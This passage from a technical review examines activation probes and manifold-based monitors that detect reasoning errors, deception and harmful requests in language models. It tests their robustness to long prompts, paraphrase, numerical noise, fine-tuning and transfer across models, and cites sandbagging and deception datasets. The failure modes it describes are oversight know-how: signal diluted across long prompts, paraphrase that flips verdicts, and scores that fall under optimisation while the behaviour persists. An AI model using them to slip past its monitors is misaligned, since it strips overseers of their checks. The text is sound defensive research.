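Plain distance treats every direction alike, but most directions may vary for reasons unrelated to errors. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use contrastive PCA, which favours directions that separate wrong steps from correct ones and penalises those that vary a lot during correct reasoning. It finds the leading directions of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

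where μ₁ and C₁ are the average and covariance of the states at the first wrong step, and μ₀ and C₀ are those of correct steps. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 50 in both groups and the same average in each. A second direction has a variance of 1 in both groups, but its averages differ by 3. Ordinary PCA would rank the first direction higher. With α set to 1, contrastive PCA gives the first a value of 0 + 50 − 50 = 0 and the second a value of 9 + 1 − 1 = 9, so it keeps the direction that reveals the error.

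Alvarez and Baheri report that a detector built this way transfers well across models and datasets. But the detector measures every state relative to the average of the solution's correct steps, so it requires labels for which steps are correct, even in the solution it is being applied to. Suppose the states were pure noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and a solution had four correct steps before an error. The correct steps would have an average squared distance of 0.75 per dimension from their own average, because they helped to determine it, while the wrong step's would be 1.25. The detector could therefore have some success even if hidden states contained no information about errors.

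The researchers call this detector a diagnostic tool and trained a second one that does not need labels when it runs. It worked well on its training datasets, but its performance collapsed on new models and datasets. It also reads the raw hidden states, so the version developers could deploy is not low-dimensional.

### Full activations against reduced ones

A clean test of how the number of dimensions affects a monitor's accuracy would train the same classifier on the same labelled states several times, changing only the number of dimensions it receives. Studies of reasoning monitors rarely do this. *H-Probes* came close by showing that extra principal components made its probe more accurate, but the probe was designed to detect tree-like structure rather than errors.

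The nearest comparison for the quality of reasoning comes from Lv and colleagues. They label good reasoning "faithful" if it is logically valid, rests on evidence and agrees with the final answer. This is different from asking whether the text reflects what the model computed. Their method has two parts:

- **The hidden state.** PCA reduces the state at the end of the reasoning to 256 dimensions, and a neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses it to 32. Several decoders then try to rebuild the 256 numbers, and the score is worse when they are uncertain or disagree.
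- **The course of uncertainty.** After each chunk of reasoning, the method measures how uncertain the model is about its eventual answer. The score is worse if this uncertainty stays flat, jumps or swings back and forth.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets and compared it with two probes that read full hidden states. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these AUROCs:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
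|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the full state | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| Small neural network on the full state | 0.718 | 0.678 |
| Uncertainty of the 32-dimensional state | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| The same, with the course of uncertainty | 0.756 | 0.729 |

The 32-dimensional score did about as well as the full-state probes, which suggests that compression lost little of the signal those probes used. The larger improvement in the last row came from adding the model's uncertainty about its answer, which is not a measure of any subspace of hidden states.

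This comparison still does not isolate the effect of dimension, because the two probes were also trained with labels and the autoencoder was not. It is also unclear why the autoencoder's score works. Lv and colleagues trained it on both good and bad reasoning, so states from bad reasoning would not necessarily differ from its training data. They produced the bad examples by adding a hint or a false answer to the prompt, and the score may partly reflect that extra text.

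Even the combined score would raise many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 95% of positive cases, it also flagged between 49% and 92% of negative ones. Lv and colleagues then rewarded models for good scores during training. For Qwen3 4B, average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 73.9%, compared with 69.6% when they rewarded only correct answers. They did not test whether the score could still identify bad reasoning after this training.

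Subhnil and colleagues instead made the representation wider, using transcoders, which approximate a layer's MLP with a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. This gave the classifier 40 to 64 times as many numbers as the hidden states. For both models, the wider input helped the classifier distinguish problems the model could almost never solve from problems where one step had ruined the solution. Superposition may explain the improvement, because features that overlap in the hidden state may become separate in a wider representation. The researchers did not test a random expansion of the same width, so the extra width alone may have helped.

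Discarding information can help a monitor transfer to new benchmarks. The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* keeps only a coarse version of a state's location. On benchmarks it had not trained on, it chose correct answers up to 21% more accurately than probes that read a single layer. The detector reads many layers and is not limited to a small subspace, so its gain came from the choice of what to discard.

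### When fewer dimensions pay

How well a probe works after dimensionality reduction depends on whether the reduction keeps the signal. Suppose good and bad reasoning differ along one direction, with a d′ of 3. A probe that reads this direction perfectly has an AUROC of 0.98. If PCA drops this direction and no other carries the signal, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

If PCA keeps the direction and drops only noise, the probe needs far fewer examples. Consider a simple probe that points from the average of the good states to the average of the bad ones, with every direction scaled to the same spread. Each average contains some error, because it comes from a limited sample. The error along one useless direction is tiny, but a full state has thousands of them. With p dimensions and m examples of each kind, the separation the probe achieves is about

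d′² / √(d′² + 2p/m)

For a d′ of 3, this gives the following AUROCs:

| Examples of each kind | All 4,096 dimensions | Ten dimensions, signal kept | Ten dimensions, signal dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With 50 examples of each kind, the designer does better on average with ten dimensions if there is at least a 40% chance that they include the signal. With 5,000 of each, that chance would have to be about 98%. Real activations are less tidy, and better training methods reduce the penalty for extra dimensions, but the advantage of a small subspace should still shrink as the amount of labelled data increases.

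Researchers studying cortex rely on dimension reduction more than those who build monitors, partly because they have less data. Sadtler and colleagues had roughly 80 trials to calibrate each day's decoder, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues had about 86,000 labelled paths from WildGuardMix for each model. Their path classifier needed far fewer, because it used only 55 features. Its average AUROC on Aegis was 0.771 with 1,700 paths and rose only to 0.816 with all 86,000. A designer can therefore train a large probe once on plentiful data, then use a few examples to adapt a classifier that reads the probe's output.

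Labelled examples are much scarcer for cases where the chain of thought gives no warning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had only 47 to 99 mismatched cases for each combination of model and dataset. With so few examples, a small subspace could help a great deal if it contained the signal, but the designer would have very little data to check whether it did.

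## Robustness tests: new inputs, numerical noise and changed models

A monitor that performs well in testing can still fail in use. Its inputs may differ from its training data (distribution shift), the server may round numbers differently, or the developer may retrain or replace the model being monitored. Researchers have tested all these changes, but mostly on probes that read full activations.

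### Longer inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's prompt. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed among large amounts of ordinary code.

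| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

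The averages fail in long prompts because ordinary tokens dilute the signal. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a million-token prompt. Learned weights help too little. Even if each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens would have only about 9% of the total weight in the longer prompt.

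Using only the highest token scores prevents harmless text from diluting the signal from a harmful passage, but in a million-token prompt some harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. Averaging scores over ten neighbouring tokens reduces the effect of these stray scores while keeping the harmful passage detectable. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same conversations, missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to the language model, although the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

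The probes failed on long prompts because of how they combined tokens, so reducing each state to ten coordinates would not have prevented the failure. Manifold-based monitors that average over a chain of thought probably have the same weakness. For example, Li and colleagues' method averages an answer's states before measuring their distance from correct reasoning, so one bad step in a very long answer would barely move the average.

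### New subjects

Changing the subject matter tests a low-dimensional design more directly, because directions that work on one dataset may not work on another. For example, Chrabąszcz and colleagues' full-state probe became much less accurate on a new harmfulness dataset.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether probes lose less performance on new datasets when they are restricted to a small subspace. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probe that used the layer's full state had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, but only 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

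The researchers then computed the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data and searched for the few that transferred best. Using 8 to 15 of these components, a probe still trained only on role-playing reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. The same number of components chosen by variance did far worse on both, and so did the components that the original probe relied on most.

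However, the search used labelled examples from the new datasets, which a developer often won't have. To avoid needing these, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the difference, and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is promising, but the study covers only one model and one training dataset.

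Choosing directions by variance can also make transfer worse. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers to trivia questions were correct. Correct and incorrect answers can differ in length or style, so they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so an answer's length and style didn't indicate whether the word was right. On new datasets, these probes did better than ones trained with ordinary labels in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

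For Gemma 2 2B, whose states have 2,304 numbers, the researchers then kept only the directions with the most activity in the training data and retrained the probe. These are the AUROCs:

| Directions kept | TriviaQA (training dataset) | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new, obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
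| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not significant |

With 16 directions, the probe kept 72% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA but had no significant success on PopQA. A developer who tested it only on TriviaQA and HaluEval would have missed this. The main benefit of a small subspace is that a probe can learn from less data, but this probe had little need for that because it had about 643,000 training examples.

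Models often respond to PopQA's ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the researchers count as a wrong answer. But this affects every row of the table, so it does not explain why the probe got worse as they removed directions.

Even directions chosen using labels can fail on a different task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) chose two directions that best predicted the quality of a model's answers. It found that correct and incorrect answers were partly separable along these directions on the training task, but largely overlapped when the directions came from a different task. Linear probes trained separately on each task still worked, so the hidden states still contained information about answer quality.

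### Reworded reasoning and random seeds

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that judge whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. They started from 750 questions and changed the reasoning in ways that should not affect the detectors' verdicts, such as paraphrasing it, reordering steps or translating it. Their own detector, SIFT, measures how far the model's hidden state moves between layers and between steps, and how early the final answer can be read from it.

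An ordinary hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on familiar data, 0.70 on new subjects and 0.62 in a new language. The corresponding figures for SIFT were 0.75, 0.71 and 0.65. Paraphrasing reversed the probe's classification in 29% of cases, compared with 8% for SIFT. But SIFT left 51% of cases unclassified, which makes it much less useful as a monitor.

The paper attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to randomness in training, not to distribution shift. To measure this, the researchers trained four copies of each detector with different random seeds and checked how often the copies disagreed about the same reasoning. However, their figures support the claim for only one of the six detectors:

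| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Due to random seeds | Due to the altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of attention patterns | 28.2% | 23.2% | 5.0% |
| Hidden-state probe | 25.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| SIFT | 10.2% | 2.8% | 7.4% |

For the two hidden-state methods, about 70% of the instability came from the altered reasoning. Even these figures need caution, because the share due to random seeds is exactly 30% for four of the six detectors, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured each one separately. The paper also reports SIFT results for GPT-4o and Claude 3, although outside researchers cannot normally read those models' hidden states.

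Kramár and colleagues provide better evidence on random seeds, having trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. Picking the seed that did best on validation data lowered the test error by a median of 0.003. Switching from a plain average to the best alternative design lowered it 13 times as much, from 0.064 to 0.025.

Random seeds should matter least for a linear probe on a few coordinates. With a standard penalty on large weights, its training has a single best solution, which every seed should reach. A monitor that uses a neural network to learn a curved manifold has no such guarantee, so its developers should train several copies with different seeds and check that they agree.

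### Rounding and batch size

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds away each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. This can happen in a language model when the server changes the batch size, the number of requests it processes together, because the batch size can affect the order of the additions.

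Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes that classify film reviews and detect spam. He ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at three batch sizes and in three number formats: float32, the most precise, and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. He compared each probe's classifications of the same examples across 174 pairs of runs.

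| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changed a verdict directly. It had a much larger effect when it changed which token the model generated, because the model then continued with different text. In bfloat16, the least precise format, changing only the batch size led to different tokens by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

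At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average because errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. Khatri could not isolate the effect of hardware because the models that ran on two types of chip also used a different number format on each. Verdicts changed about equally often whether or not the chip changed.

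Chains of thought are far longer than 20 tokens, so two runs of the same prompt will often produce different reasoning. If the model reasons soundly in one run and badly in the other, a good monitor should reach different verdicts. In Khatri's tests, by contrast, the correct label depended only on the review or message, so at least one of two conflicting verdicts had to be wrong. To test a reasoning monitor for numerical noise, researchers would need to run the same written reasoning through the model under each setting.

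The directions in which the states varied most also had the most rounding noise (rank correlation 0.88), so dropping weak principal components would not filter out the noise. In bfloat16, the noise was only about 1% of a state's length, so a linear probe with a wide margin between its two classes is safe from it, whether or not the probe uses a small subspace.

Methods based on nearest neighbours are more sensitive to numerical noise. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered some of a state's ten nearest neighbours even at the prompt, where the average overlap between the original and new sets was 0.95. By the 20th generated token the overlap was 0.45, mostly because the texts had diverged. Khatri warns that this could affect monitors that depend on local structure. The risk probably depends on how the monitor uses the neighbours. Rounding mostly swaps neighbours that are almost equally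 far away, so their average distance hardly changes, but a vote among their labels could change.

### Updates to the same model

Developers often update a model without retraining its monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the model's weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

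Quantization rarely did much harm to the probes, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the type. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it ended below 0.70. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information had large drops, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

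The information was usually still present in the updated model. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on that model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan then showed that retraining was often unnecessary. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a linear map from the new states to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped states. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. But the average results were much better, and probes for personal information returned to about their original level.

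The repair works much like the alignment of neural decoders, with identical prompts in place of repeated movements.

A fixed probe can tolerate some rotation. Suppose two groups of states differ along one direction with a d′ of 3, the noise is equal in all directions, and fine-tuning turns the direction by 45 degrees. The old probe's separation falls to 3 × cos 45°, or about 2.1, but its AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.93. A turn of 80 degrees would lower it to 0.64. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that old probes can keep working on distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, and this tolerance may be the reason.

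Longer training can move the representation much further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps, though after realignment they could again read what the model stored. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that activation monitors can also become unreliable when developers optimise a model against them, because a monitor's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

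Duan suggests that probes for personal information are fragile because they rely on low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily, but he did not test this. If he is right, a monitor built on the leading principal components would be more stable after fine-tuning than a full-state probe, but it would miss the personal information even before fine-tuning.

Most of Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt. In a small check with 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Reasoning monitors also read text the model has generated, so they may need checking even more often.

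### Moving a monitor to a different model

Two models trained separately do not share coordinates, even if their states have the same width. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved safety probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. The average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. In Oskin's small models, even changing the random seed produced different directions for the same concepts, which may explain this result.

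Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by describing each state by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

1. They run the anchor texts, 300 of them for the mathematics tests, through each model and store the resulting states.
2. For a new text, they measure the angle between its state and each anchor's state in the same model. This gives 300 angles, whatever the width of the model.
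3. They train a probe on these angles in one model.
4. In another model, they compute the angles to the same 300 anchor texts and apply the probe unchanged.

The angle between states u and v is

angle(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

If we rotate every state in a model by the same amount, each dot product u · v and each length stays the same, so the angles do too. For example, a state at (1, 0) makes an angle of 0 degrees with an anchor at (2, 0) and 90 degrees with one at (0, 1). If we turn all three points by 30 degrees, their coordinates change but the angles are still 0 and 90 degrees. In the main version, the researchers join the states from all the layers into one long list before measuring the angle, so they don't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

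The method still requires the models to arrange texts in similar ways. If one model represents two problems almost identically and another represents them very differently, the models' angles will differ and the probe may fail.

The researchers tested whether a probe could predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. They trained it on the competition problems in MATH and also tested it on the school problems in GSM8K:

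| Test | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

On GSM8K, the anchored probe did better after transfer to another model than the standard probe did on its original model. But anchors did not help when probes were trained on one safety dataset and tested on another, where the average AUROC was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without. One likely reason is that the anchor texts did not cover real conversations well, since these were further from the anchors than the curated prompts were.

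The probe failed to transfer to GPT-OSS 20B on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model's own states reached 0.787, so the states contained the information but the transferred probe did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its components, may contribute to the failure.

As with Chrabąszcz and colleagues' early predictions of mathematical errors, the probe may partly be detecting how hard the problem is. Problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so the results are better evidence that models represent difficulty in similar ways than that they share a representation of faulty reasoning.

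Anchors also seemed to help after fine-tuning, but on Qwen2.5 7B much of the benefit may have come from combining layers. Standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC on this model, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012. Anchored probes that used a single layer lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than the standard probes. Testing this explanation would require comparing the six-layer anchored probe with a standard probe that reads the same layers.

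Unlike aligning neural decoders, using anchors does not require fitting a map. This avoids overfitting a map, but it leaves no way to correct differences in how two models arrange the same texts.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared ways to move linear probes between models using maps fitted on unlabelled neutral text. Flexible maps matched the two models' states on that text more closely than simple rotations did, but probes transferred less well through them. A close fit on neutral text is therefore not enough to show that a monitor will work on another model.

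In principle, a small subspace would be much easier to align. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, while a rotation of ten dimensions has 45, so a few hundred texts could be enough to fit it. But the designer would first have to find the corresponding ten dimensions in the new model, and choosing them by variance can easily go wrong, as the results on new subjects show.

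### Ordinary probes and manifold-based monitors

Most of this evidence concerns probes that read full activations. Some studies tested flat subspaces or paths, but none tested a monitor that models the curved surface on which states lie.

| Change | Evidence on ordinary probes | Evidence on low-dimensional or manifold-based monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | Averages failed; short windows repaired them (Kramár and colleagues) | Not tested |
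| New subjects | Performance usually fell | Flat subspaces helped or hurt, depending on the directions kept (Yoo and Skapars; Bhandari and colleagues) |
| Reworded reasoning | Many verdicts changed (Mohammad and colleagues) | A path detector changed fewer, but gave no verdict on half the cases, and the figures are doubtful |
| Numerical noise | Very few verdicts changed on identical text (Khatri) | Neighbours changed, but no monitor that uses them was tested |
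| Fine-tuning | Large drops were common; realignment repaired them (Duan) | Not tested |
| A different model | Direct transfer failed; anchors often worked (Bakker and Louizos) | Not tested |

The anchored probes are the closest to an exception, because they describe a state by its position relative to other states, using 300 or 600 numbers instead of thousands. But they do not estimate the shape of the region that states occupy or limit the states to a few directions before measuring the angles.

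When fine-tuning shifts a model's activity, a linear probe can keep producing plausible scores that no longer mean much. A manifold-based monitor that flags unusual states, by contrast, would probably start flagging ordinary work, because the new states would lie far from the old manifold. Developers would notice this failure sooner, but the monitor would be useless until they repaired it.

Duan's repair might work here too. A linear map can restore a curved surface to its old position as easily as a flat one if fine-tuning has only rotated or stretched the space. It could not reverse a change like the one Tiblias and colleagues found, where a circle of dates became separate clusters when the prompt contained a different question. To find out which kind of change fine-tuning causes, researchers could fit a manifold before fine-tuning, realign the updated model's states using one set of prompts,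 and count false alarms on another.
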